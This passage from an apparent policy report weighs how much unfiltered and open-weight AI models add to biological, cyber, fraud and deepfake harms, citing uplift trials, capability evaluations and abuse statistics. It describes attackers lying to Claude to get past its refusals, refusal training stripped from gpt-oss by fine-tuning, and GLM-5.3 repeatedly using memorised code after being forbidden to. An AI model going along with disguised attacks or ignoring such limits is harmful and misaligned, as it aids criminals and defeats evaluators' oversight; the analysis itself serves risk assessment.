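Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three-quarters.

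The trial was too small to measure such a rare outcome reliably. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People who cite it as proof that models don't help novices therefore overstate its result.

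Partial progress is more informative. In the model group, 69 percent grew cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models multiply a novice's success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one, but it uses much more of the data.

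Calculating Δ*p* from the ratio of 1.4 also requires a novice's chance of success without a model. If that chance is one in a hundred, multiplying it by 1.4 adds four in a thousand, four times the figure in the earlier example with 10,000 expected deaths. If it is one in 100,000, the same ratio adds four in a million. Nobody knows that chance for a real attack, and the trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do, including getting the materials and setting up a laboratory.

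### Novices at a computer

The effect looks much larger when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, which evaluates models for developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one longer task, either with or without models.

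Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 4.16, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. On the virology test, novices with models scored 28 percent, compared with 22 percent for experts. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The written questions also depended on just ten people, so the result might be different with another ten.

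Models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, novices with models scored 25 percent, while a model by itself scored 49 percent. Uplift could therefore grow as people learn to use models better, even if the models stay the same.

Models didn't help on one long virology task, where people scored 58 percent without them and 53 percent with them. Everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the main advantage of having a model, which is finding the right source. That fits Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard, but the evidence is hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused.

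Nearly 90 percent of participants with models gave no sign of trouble getting past safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered misuse. That conclusion may be too harsh, because a good filter should often answer questions about ordinary laboratory practice. When OpenAI's researchers ran four biology tests on gpt-oss, it refused many of the questions on only one test, because most of the questions weren't openly malicious.

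### Written attack plans

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in which 527 novices planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group planned with internet search alone and another with an unreleased model. A third group planned without the model and then used it to revise their work. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

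Amazon counted uplift as "material" only if the model improved some score by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both when people started from scratch and when they revised a plan. Only the radiological scenario met this standard. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filter, and reports that the model no longer met the standard in a second test.

Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in the biological scenario. In the chemical scenario, the model helped people revise the practical side of their plans, but not enough to meet that standard, and it did not improve the science. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as at least equal to an expert's in 69 percent of the chemical cases they judged, compared with 19 percent of the biological ones. Perhaps people in the internet group found equally good chemistry instruction elsewhere, or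 perhaps novices couldn't turn good instruction into a better plan.

Requiring improvement in both comparisons protects against flukes, but it could miss a model that helps only people who start from nothing, as many novice attackers would. The scores are experts' guesses about plans that nobody carried out, and the company was testing its own product.

Other recent evidence on chemical weapons is thin. Three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic. Two thought it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it the lowest possible score, meaning it was no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon, but objects to the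 small number of experts and the lack of any independent check.

### Trained scientists

A trained biologist already has many of the skills that the novices lacked. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a complete procedure for making a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. They had no background in weapons, and the method was already in the scientific literature. The version of Mythos they used had no refusal training.

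Graders checked each procedure at 18 points where a mistake would guarantee failure. The 12 biologists who used Mythos averaged 4.3 such mistakes, and the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. But even the best procedure contained two of these mistakes, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect one would be hard for experts to carry out.

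These groups are too small to compare closely. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5 made an average of 5.6 mistakes, fewer than people using its successor, perhaps because the Opus 4.5 users had four days instead of three. Mythos working alone averaged 4.0 mistakes over five attempts, so the biologists apparently added little.

In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much better because of the model. They also noticed that Mythos sometimes developed a user's unworkable idea in detail with no warning that it wouldn't work.

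Two months later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 still couldn't replace the world-leading specialists needed for a new kind of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In the same system card, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could make up for missing specialist knowledge. It paired five biologists, two of whom specialised in plant disease, with people skilled at using language models and asked them to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists' teams, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have done the task without the model.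 However, every team used the model, so the exercise didn't measure uplift.

Anthropic treats its recent models as able to help someone with a basic technical education make a known biological or chemical weapon, but says this is hard to establish with confidence. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out such help. These decisions are reasonable precautions, but they reflect the developers' uncertainty and aren't further evidence that the models can provide it.

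### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* considers a hypothetical attacker who has machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's researchers did what such an attacker might do.

OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. It soon refused almost nothing, and its general abilities stayed intact. To make it more dangerous, they also trained it on biology problems while it had access to a web browser.

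On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. The retrained model beat the experts' score of roughly 20 percent. Some of that gain came from new training, but much of it came from knowledge that the refusals had hidden. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI based its decision to publish largely on comparisons with other models. Retrained gpt-oss scored below o3, an OpenAI model then available to the public, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. The researchers used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. On SecureBio's tests, retrained gpt-oss roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points higher than a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model fell short of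 the company's "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

OpenAI didn't retrain the rival open-weight models to be dangerous, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. This makes the finding of low marginal risk more convincing, even though OpenAI wanted to release the model. The estimate of the model's absolute danger is less secure. The researchers used fairly simple tools and small training datasets, and they admit that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. O3 also no longer represented the best available help, because OpenAI had decided in July 2025 to treat its newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

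The result applies only to gpt-oss, an open-weight model from August 2025. OpenAI's researchers warned that even small open models might eventually reach High capability. Developers of the much stronger open-weight models of 2026 can't rely on this result and would have to repeat the exercise.

### Why the results differ

The age of the models explains some of the disagreement. In an early trial by RAND, an American research institute, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some using models from the summer of 2023 and some without models. Gupta and colleagues report that the trial found no significant difference between the two groups. But Hong's and Zhang's studies both used models from around mid-2025 and still got very different results. The main reason is probably that novices in one study had to complete tasks in a laboratory, while those in the other had to answer questions.

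Laboratory work depends partly on *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. A cook can read that dough should feel right, for example, without knowing how that feels. Some biosecurity researchers think the need for tacit knowledge protects the public, because a model can only describe a skill that a novice needs to practise or see. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which supports that view.

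Practice still matters, but other results from the same trial give reason to doubt that the need for it will keep novices out for long. Biologists had thought beginners needed a mentor to learn to grow cells, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one, and models helped more on this task than on any other. On another task, the models held people back by giving wrong answers, a failure of knowledge that newer models may not repeat.

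Measured uplift also depends on the comparison group. Hong and colleagues blocked even the AI summaries that search engines now show, and Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023. An internet-only group is a fair baseline for measuring how much AI has added, but not for measuring what a filter prevents, because most people without an unfiltered model would use a filtered one. The main trials didn't compare unfiltered models with filtered ones. A filtered model would still answer many ordinary laboratory questions, so an unfiltered one would add less to it than to the internet alone.

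The internet groups also worked under artificial limits. In the laboratory trial, they couldn't email an expert or post a question on a forum. A real attacker could take a university course or recruit a biologist, which would make a model less important to him. He could also spend years instead of eight weeks, and it's hard to say whether the extra time would make the model more or less important.

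### Whose abilities a filter would change

Filters are most likely to stop novices, but the laboratory trial suggests that most novices would fail anyway. However, there are far more novices than virologists, so even a tiny increase in each novice's chance of success could add up to a serious risk.

A trained scientist can probably do more with a model's answer than a novice can. When testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them into their plans. A scientist who intends harm may also have the laboratory skills that a model can't supply. A filter that stopped such a scientist could therefore prevent more harm than one that stopped a novice. But the scientist would ask many of the same questions as honest colleagues, and might pass the checks required to use a less filtered model.

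A state weapons programme has its own specialists and laboratories. It can also afford the kind of fine-tuning that OpenAI tried, so refusals in an open-weight model would barely slow it down. A filter on a hosted model withholds only the capabilities that the best open-weight model lacks. Judging by Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5, those capabilities were of some value to well-resourced attackers in June 2026. If open-weight models catch up in biology as fast as Lambert thinks they do in general, they would have matched Mythos 5 by about November.

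## How much an unfiltered model adds to hacking and fraud

Hacking is easier to test than biology because researchers can let a model break into a practice network without hurting anyone, but they can't let a volunteer release a virus. These tests show fairly well what a model can do on its own. They show less about Δ*p*, because criminals can also use older tools, hire accomplices, and target victims who haven't installed last year's updates.

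### How far open-weight models lag

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in July 2026. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and web security. Eighteen tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, eight required ten or more years in the field, and the rest fell in between.

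GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

UK AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack. Its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers. Breaking all the way through it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got to about step 11, roughly as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't a leading hacking model even when it was new.

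UK AISI estimated from these results that the lag was 4 to 7 months. It had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the practice network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra runs would help if the model fails at random, but not if it gets stuck in the same place every time.

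The practice network had no defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded there might still fail against a well-run bank. UK AISI also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long task. However, the institute probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

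The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) similarly judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be close to that of Opus 4.6. But both CAISI and UK AISI compared it with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had ever recorded. UK AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its result whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

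Kimi K3 performed worse than the leading models when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July. It reached step 17 of a practice attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. The gap was wider on a test built from 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The leading models took full control of the target for about 20 flaws, and K3 for none.

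The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A criminal who signs up for Claude Fable gets the filtered version, so an open-weight model may already be the best help available to him, even if it is months behind the frontier.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained its next model specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A month after the weights came out, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

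Anthropic used the same Chrome flaws. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second test, on 100 tasks drawn from open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control 4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 percent, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did.

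These success rates are low, but a failed attempt costs an attacker very little. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), Anthropic produced one exploit for a publicly known flaw for $20.40. In another trial, an Anthropic researcher had the model look for flaws in a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker. Because the researcher was a specialist, the trial is better evidence of how much an expert can now do in a short time than of what a beginner could do.

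Mythos Preview's most feared skill reached an open-weight model in under five months. In April, Lambert had expected this to take 6 to 18 months.

Estimates of the overall lag still differ. In its September 17 assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a longer lag using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Z.ai's own scores, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), put the model level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at building exploits, with 54.4 percent against 78.0. GLM-5.3 could still have caught up with Mythos Preview, which is older than Mythos 5.

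Anthropic and OpenAI both sell models that compete with GLM-5.3, and both gain if customers and legislators come to see open Chinese models as reckless. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with strong hacking skills three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But Anthropic is not the only source on the model's abilities. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

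The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved from one machine to another inside a simulated network and repaired its own programs when they failed. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the previous model was strongest on short technical problems.

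Irregular also found that GLM-5.3's memory of open-source code may have inflated some scores. It planted flaws in open-source programs and had the model look for them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the code, sometimes for an early clue and sometimes only to confirm what it had already found. When Irregular forbade this in a separate test, the model repeatedly did it anyway. Memory probably helps much less in a real attack. A model that remembers the clean version of a program can spot a newly planted flaw, but a flaw that has been there for years is probably in the remembered version too.

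Anthropic's claims about the filter warrant more caution than its claims about ability. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The 100 percent figure came from a copy whose refusals Anthropic had removed, so it doesn't measure how well the filter works on an unmodified copy. The simulation also ran no code, so it tested whether the model would go along with an attack but couldn't show whether the attack would have worked.

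Irregular's result is more damaging to Z.ai because Irregular tested the official release of GLM-5.3, which refused none of the 13 scenarios. Yet the same release refused over 90 percent of requests on a standard test of harmful questions. Its refusal training apparently catches openly malicious questions but misses a hacking job presented as a series of technical tasks. So for hacking, GLM-5.3 was close to unfiltered as released.

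### What a criminal gains

Within days of the release of GLM-5.2, an open model, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. But he also said that much of the AI-written malware seen so far isn't very good, and that few criminals yet have the skill to use models on a large scale. This matters for Δ*p* because a model that could triple an attacker's output adds little for an attacker who can't set it up. A less capable model that installs itself in five minutes could add more.

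In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the danger lies in models that criminals can run privately, even if closed ones are better at hacking. Cybercrime is an economy in which some people sell access to networks, others sell tools, and others move the money. Saxe says no single task limits most of this economy, so a model that helps a little with every task could change it more than one that excels at writing exploits. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but if it is right, tests like the ones on Chrome miss much of what an unfiltered model adds.

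Fraud supports his view, because a model can help a fraudster who has no hacking skill. In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. When a language model researched the recipients and wrote the emails without human help, 54 percent clicked the link. Emails by human experts also got 54 percent, and an ordinary mass-mailed scam got 12 percent. These rates are rough, because each group had only about 25 people. They suggest that the model mainly makes personalized scams cheaper, so fraudsters can give every victim the attention they once saved for rich ones.

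In the formula for expected harm, fraud is almost the opposite of a biological attack. *H* is small, but many people intend to commit fraud and they often succeed. Suppose 10,000 fraudsters each steal $20,000 a year, and a model helps them steal 10 percent more. Victims then lose an extra $20 million a year, an estimate that doesn't require guessing at one-in-a-thousand probabilities.

A filter prevents only a small part of this misuse. Heiding and colleagues used filtered hosted models, which still wrote the innocent-looking emails. Some later steps, such as building a fake login page for a named bank, are easier for a filter to catch.

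Faked voices and faces pose a similar problem. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated copies of his colleagues. A service that clones voices for audiobooks uses much the same technology, but it can require proof that the speaker agreed. Fraudsters can avoid that check by running a cloning program on their own computers.

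### Chatbots sold to criminals

Chatbots advertised on criminal forums as "without limits" are often filtered models that have been repackaged. WormGPT ran on an open model in 2023, but in June 2025 the security company Cato Networks traced two later chatbots sold under the same name to Grok, xAI's hosted model, and Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. In August 2026 another security company, ThreatDown, found that a service sold as unfiltered was reselling access to Grok.

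A seller who does this depends on the company he is abusing. His customers' requests pass through xAI's computers, so xAI can read them, close the accounts and strengthen the filter. The filter already has some effect, since customers would hardly pay a middleman for answers they could get by asking Grok directly, but not enough to put him out of business.

Capable open-weight models could replace the malicious chatbots that criminals buy. Roye Bass, who studies ransomware at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that criminals who used to buy these chatbots, or stolen access to hosted ones, can now download GLM-5.2 and use it to write phishing emails and fraud scripts. This removes both the seller and the provider that might have noticed the misuse. Small-time criminals who can't afford the hardware will presumably keep renting access from someone who has it.

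### Attacks that used filtered models

The best-documented attacks involve hosted models with filters. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude helped choose which data to take and write the threats. The same report described a Telegram bot that helped people run romance scams. It had more than 10,000 users a month and offered Claude for messages that needed emotional intelligence.

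In September 2025, Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude in a larger attack on about 30 companies and government bodies. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), an essay reposted by QOSHE, quotes Anthropic's description of it as the first documented large-scale attack without substantial human intervention. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at only a handful of decisions. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The hackers had to check Claude's results because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

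OpenAI reported the same year that Iranian hackers had tried to use its models for phishing, malware and influence operations. In November 2025, Google reported that Russian military hackers had sent targets in Ukraine malware that queried an open-weight model while running. The model was on a hosting service, so a company could still have cut off the hackers' access.

In these cases, the attackers got past the model's refusals by lying about what the work was for. Anthropic then spotted the pattern across their accounts, banned them and warned the victims. This monitoring was a second safeguard, which a model running on the attackers' own computers would not have had. Nobody knows how much damage the bans prevented, because the attackers may have carried on with another model.

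A state-backed group deceived Claude, a filtered model, and risked discovery, when it could have run an open-weight model in private. Open models were 6 to 10 months behind in September 2025, and the group presumably thought the extra skill was worth the risk. As that lag shrinks, such groups have less reason to expose themselves to Anthropic, because they can run a model about as skilled as Claude on their own machines.

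Hosted models are also overrepresented in published cases of attacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can write threat reports because they can see what their users do, but no one can write such a report for GLM-5.3.

### A quiet month

In *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, published on October 6, 2026, Lambert argues that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold people associated with Mythos, yet more than a month after anyone could download it, there was little public evidence that anything had changed. According to Blanco, Lambert concludes that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model, the world would probably have been more or less all right. Existing trends would have accelerated, with more incidents but no sudden leap. Lambert adds that most of the known attacks have been publicly attributed to closed models, which is true but expected, because closed models are monitored.

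He admits he has a lot to learn about how the security world works, and he expects the question to take years to settle.

A month without reported attacks proves little. Attack code doesn't show which model wrote it, so investigators can seldom tell whether it came from GLM-5.3, Claude or a person. Attacks also take time to prepare, because a gang has to get the model running, learn what it is good at and choose a target. The victim may not discover the break-in for months, or may never announce it. And if GLM-5.3 only lets existing gangs attack more victims, ransomware attacks will rise with nothing to connect the increase to one model.

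Still, a month without news of attacks is some evidence against harm from GLM-5.3, and its strength depends on the kind of harm. Suppose someone thought there was a 50 percent chance that the model would quickly set off a wave of spectacular attacks. Such a wave would be hard to miss, so its chance of staying out of the news for a month might be 50 percent. Without a wave, the chance of a month with no such news is perhaps 95 percent. After a month without news, the probability of a wave should therefore fall from 50 to about 34 percent. A slow rise in ordinary crime would be easier to miss. If it had a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed for a month, the same lack of news would lower its probability only from 50 to 49 percent.

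The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is real. Lambert's evidence counts against the prediction that an open Mythos would bring immediate catastrophe. It has little bearing on Saxe's worry, or on Baker's observation that criminals haven't yet learned to use what they have.

Much of the work published since then, including the Irregular and Japanese tests, concerns ability. The best new evidence on actual attacks is the annual review of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which covers the country's most serious incidents. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses. It Revealed Them* that 88 percent of incidents in large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the abuse of real users' accounts. The NCSC also found that most of the capability in recent state-backed incidents came from exploiting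 known flaws rather than from advanced AI running an attack from start to finish.

By December the subject had reached Congress. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson (2026) cited three recent cyber incidents when urging two House subcommittees to strengthen the country's institutions. But an attack can involve AI without involving an open or unfiltered model, so a rise in AI-assisted incidents wouldn't by itself refute Lambert.

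The NCSC's findings support him in one respect, since attackers who get in through old flaws don't need a model like Mythos. But a cheap model could help them most with those same flaws. When a software company announces a flaw and releases a fix, attackers have to work out how to exploit it before their victims install the update. That used to take a skilled person days or weeks, and many attackers never managed it. Anthropic's $20.40 exploit was for a flaw of this kind. A hospital that took a month to install updates was often safe in practice because few people could attack it in time, but GLM-5.3 makes that delay much riskier.

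## Sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery

A *deepfake* is a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of a real person. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate needs only her photograph and a few minutes. Sexual deepfakes have identifiable victims and are already common, so assessing the harm doesn't require guessing whether Δ*p* is one in a thousand. Open image models have made this abuse considerably worse, as Kapoor and colleagues concluded. People still dispute how much of it a filter would prevent and what else the filter would block.

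Before 2022, making a convincing fake took skill with photo-editing software, or patience with AI tools that often gave poor results. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) says this changed in 2022, when image generators began to produce photorealistic pictures from short descriptions. Apps and websites known as *nudifiers* now let users with no technical knowledge turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Euronews (2026) puts downloads of deepfake pornography apps at more than 705 million worldwide, though one person may download several apps and may not use them to make a picture.

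### What the hotlines count

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child abuse imagery online and works to get it removed. In *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), it reports that it identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14 percent more than the year before. "Realistic" has a legal meaning here, because UK law treats an AI image like a photograph if nobody could tell the two apart. The IWF counts cartoons and other obviously artificial pictures separately.

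The overall rise was modest, but there was a large shift to video. According to YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), 3,443 of the items were videos, an increase of 26,385 percent. That percentage is so large mostly because the starting number was tiny. The figures imply that the IWF found only about 13 such videos in 2024, and that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. Offenders didn't necessarily make fewer still images, because the IWF can count only what it finds.

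AI images made up about 1 percent of the abuse images the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) acted on in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. For video, the share was about 5 percent, judging by the 63,682 criminal videos in the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*. According to Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 65 percent of the AI videos were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 percent of other videos.

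Other counts have risen faster because they measure different things. According to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), the IWF received 491 reports containing such material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. One report can cover many images. In the United States, the national hotline received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, but Kamachee and colleagues note that these include grooming guides and nudifier apps as well as images.

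Children are reporting more fake sexual images. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* describes a service that lets British children request the removal of sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake, more than the 397 in all of 2025. Some of these fakes may not involve AI.

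All of these figures probably miss some AI material. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) explains that IWF analysts label an item as AI-generated based on signs such as obvious mistakes, which better models make less often. The analysts used to look for a glossy, airbrushed finish, but they now also find AI images that are as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs.

The IWF often sees new AI images of children it already knows from photographs of real abuse, and offenders use pictures of real children to train their models. The argument that a synthetic image has no victim, and that someone running a model at home therefore harms no one, fails for much of this material, as it does for a sexual deepfake of a neighbour.

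### Which models people misuse

Kamachee and colleagues tried to find out which video generators people use for sexual content. In October 2025 they identified ten families of open-weight video models with more than 10,000 downloads each in the previous month. They searched for each family on six Reddit forums, on a large site for sharing models and on an archive of that site. They divided each family's share of the sexual results by its share of the ordinary results. A ratio above 1 means a family is more prominent in sexual content than expected from its general popularity.

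They single out four families, each of which scored above 1 on at least one measure. The most widely used made up 40 percent of results on the sexual Reddit forums and 16 percent on the ordinary ones, a ratio of about 2.5. But among finished videos on the model-sharing site, it made up 94 percent of the sexual ones and 91 percent of the ordinary ones, so it dominated sexual videos there mainly because it dominated videos of both kinds. Another of the four scored above 2 on one measure and below 0.2 on the other two. There is good evidence that a few open-weight models account for most of this content, but weaker evidence about which ones are used for it disproportionately.

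The study also uses sexual content in general as a proxy for abuse, so it counts a video of an imaginary adult the same as one of a real woman who never agreed to it.

The paper blames developers who train on web data without effectively removing sexual material, add no adequate safeguards afterwards, and then publish the weights. Of the developers' ten technical reports, only one mentioned filtering sexual material from the training data, in a single sentence, and none described testing what the model could do after harmful fine-tuning. The report that mentioned filtering covers the most widely used model family. Either its filter was weak or users taught the model what the filter had removed.

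Better evidence for filtering comes from three generations of Stability AI's image generator. The company trained the first on poorly filtered web data, which turned out to include child abuse images. It removed adult content before training the second, and seems to have reversed that decision for the third after users complained. On the model-sharing site, three sexual search terms returned at least 179,000 results for the first generation, 128 for the second and at least 300,000 for the third.

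These totals exaggerate the effect of the filter, because the second generation was unpopular for all uses. Published sexual adaptations fell from about 37,000 for the first generation to 186 for the second, but the study's ratios imply that ordinary adaptations also fell, from roughly 76,000 to 930. Relative to ordinary adaptations, sexual ones still fell by about 60 percent. The filter itself probably caused some of the unpopularity, and people who disliked the filter could keep using the first generation.

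The main objection to filtering new models is that the old ones are already public. Kamachee and colleagues reply that extra effort deters many people even when it can't stop everyone. They compare deepfakes to pirated films, citing research in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. They also note that many perpetrators are minors with little technical skill. The comparison is plausible for a teenager acting on impulse, but less so for organised offenders, who can share a working model with each other.

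### The Grok scandal

A hosted model gives its provider more ways to prevent this abuse. OpenAI launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 with filters on its training data, requests and finished pictures. Researchers got it to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make deepfakes of individuals on a large scale.

xAI took a different approach with Grok, which it deliberately allowed to make sexual videos. When Kamachee and colleagues measured its use on Reddit in November 2025, it was still less prominent in sexual content than in ordinary content. A few weeks later, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, found that Grok would edit photos of real people on request. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, a photo and a few words were enough to have Grok undress someone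 or put them in a sexual pose, and some of the people in the photos were children.

At the peak, on January 8, 2026, one researcher counted 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. Vergnolle's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse made by Grok is an extrapolation from a sample by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which counted sexualised images that appeared to show children. The figure is nearly three times the IWF's total for 2025, but the two aren't comparable because IWF analysts check each item against criminal law.

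Grok's safeguards were weak long before the scandal. Vergnolle cites press reports that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but X did not assess Grok in any of its three reports, and in one it classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle's article is an opinion piece, and some of the accusations it relays come from lawsuits, including the claim that xAI trained Grok on abuse images.

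Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. X then said it had introduced measures to stop users editing pictures of people into explicit ones. According to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but kept the case open, and California and the UK's privacy regulator began their own inquiries.

The restrictions did not solve the problem. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented. In June, five months after the scandal, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit deepfakes were still on the platform.

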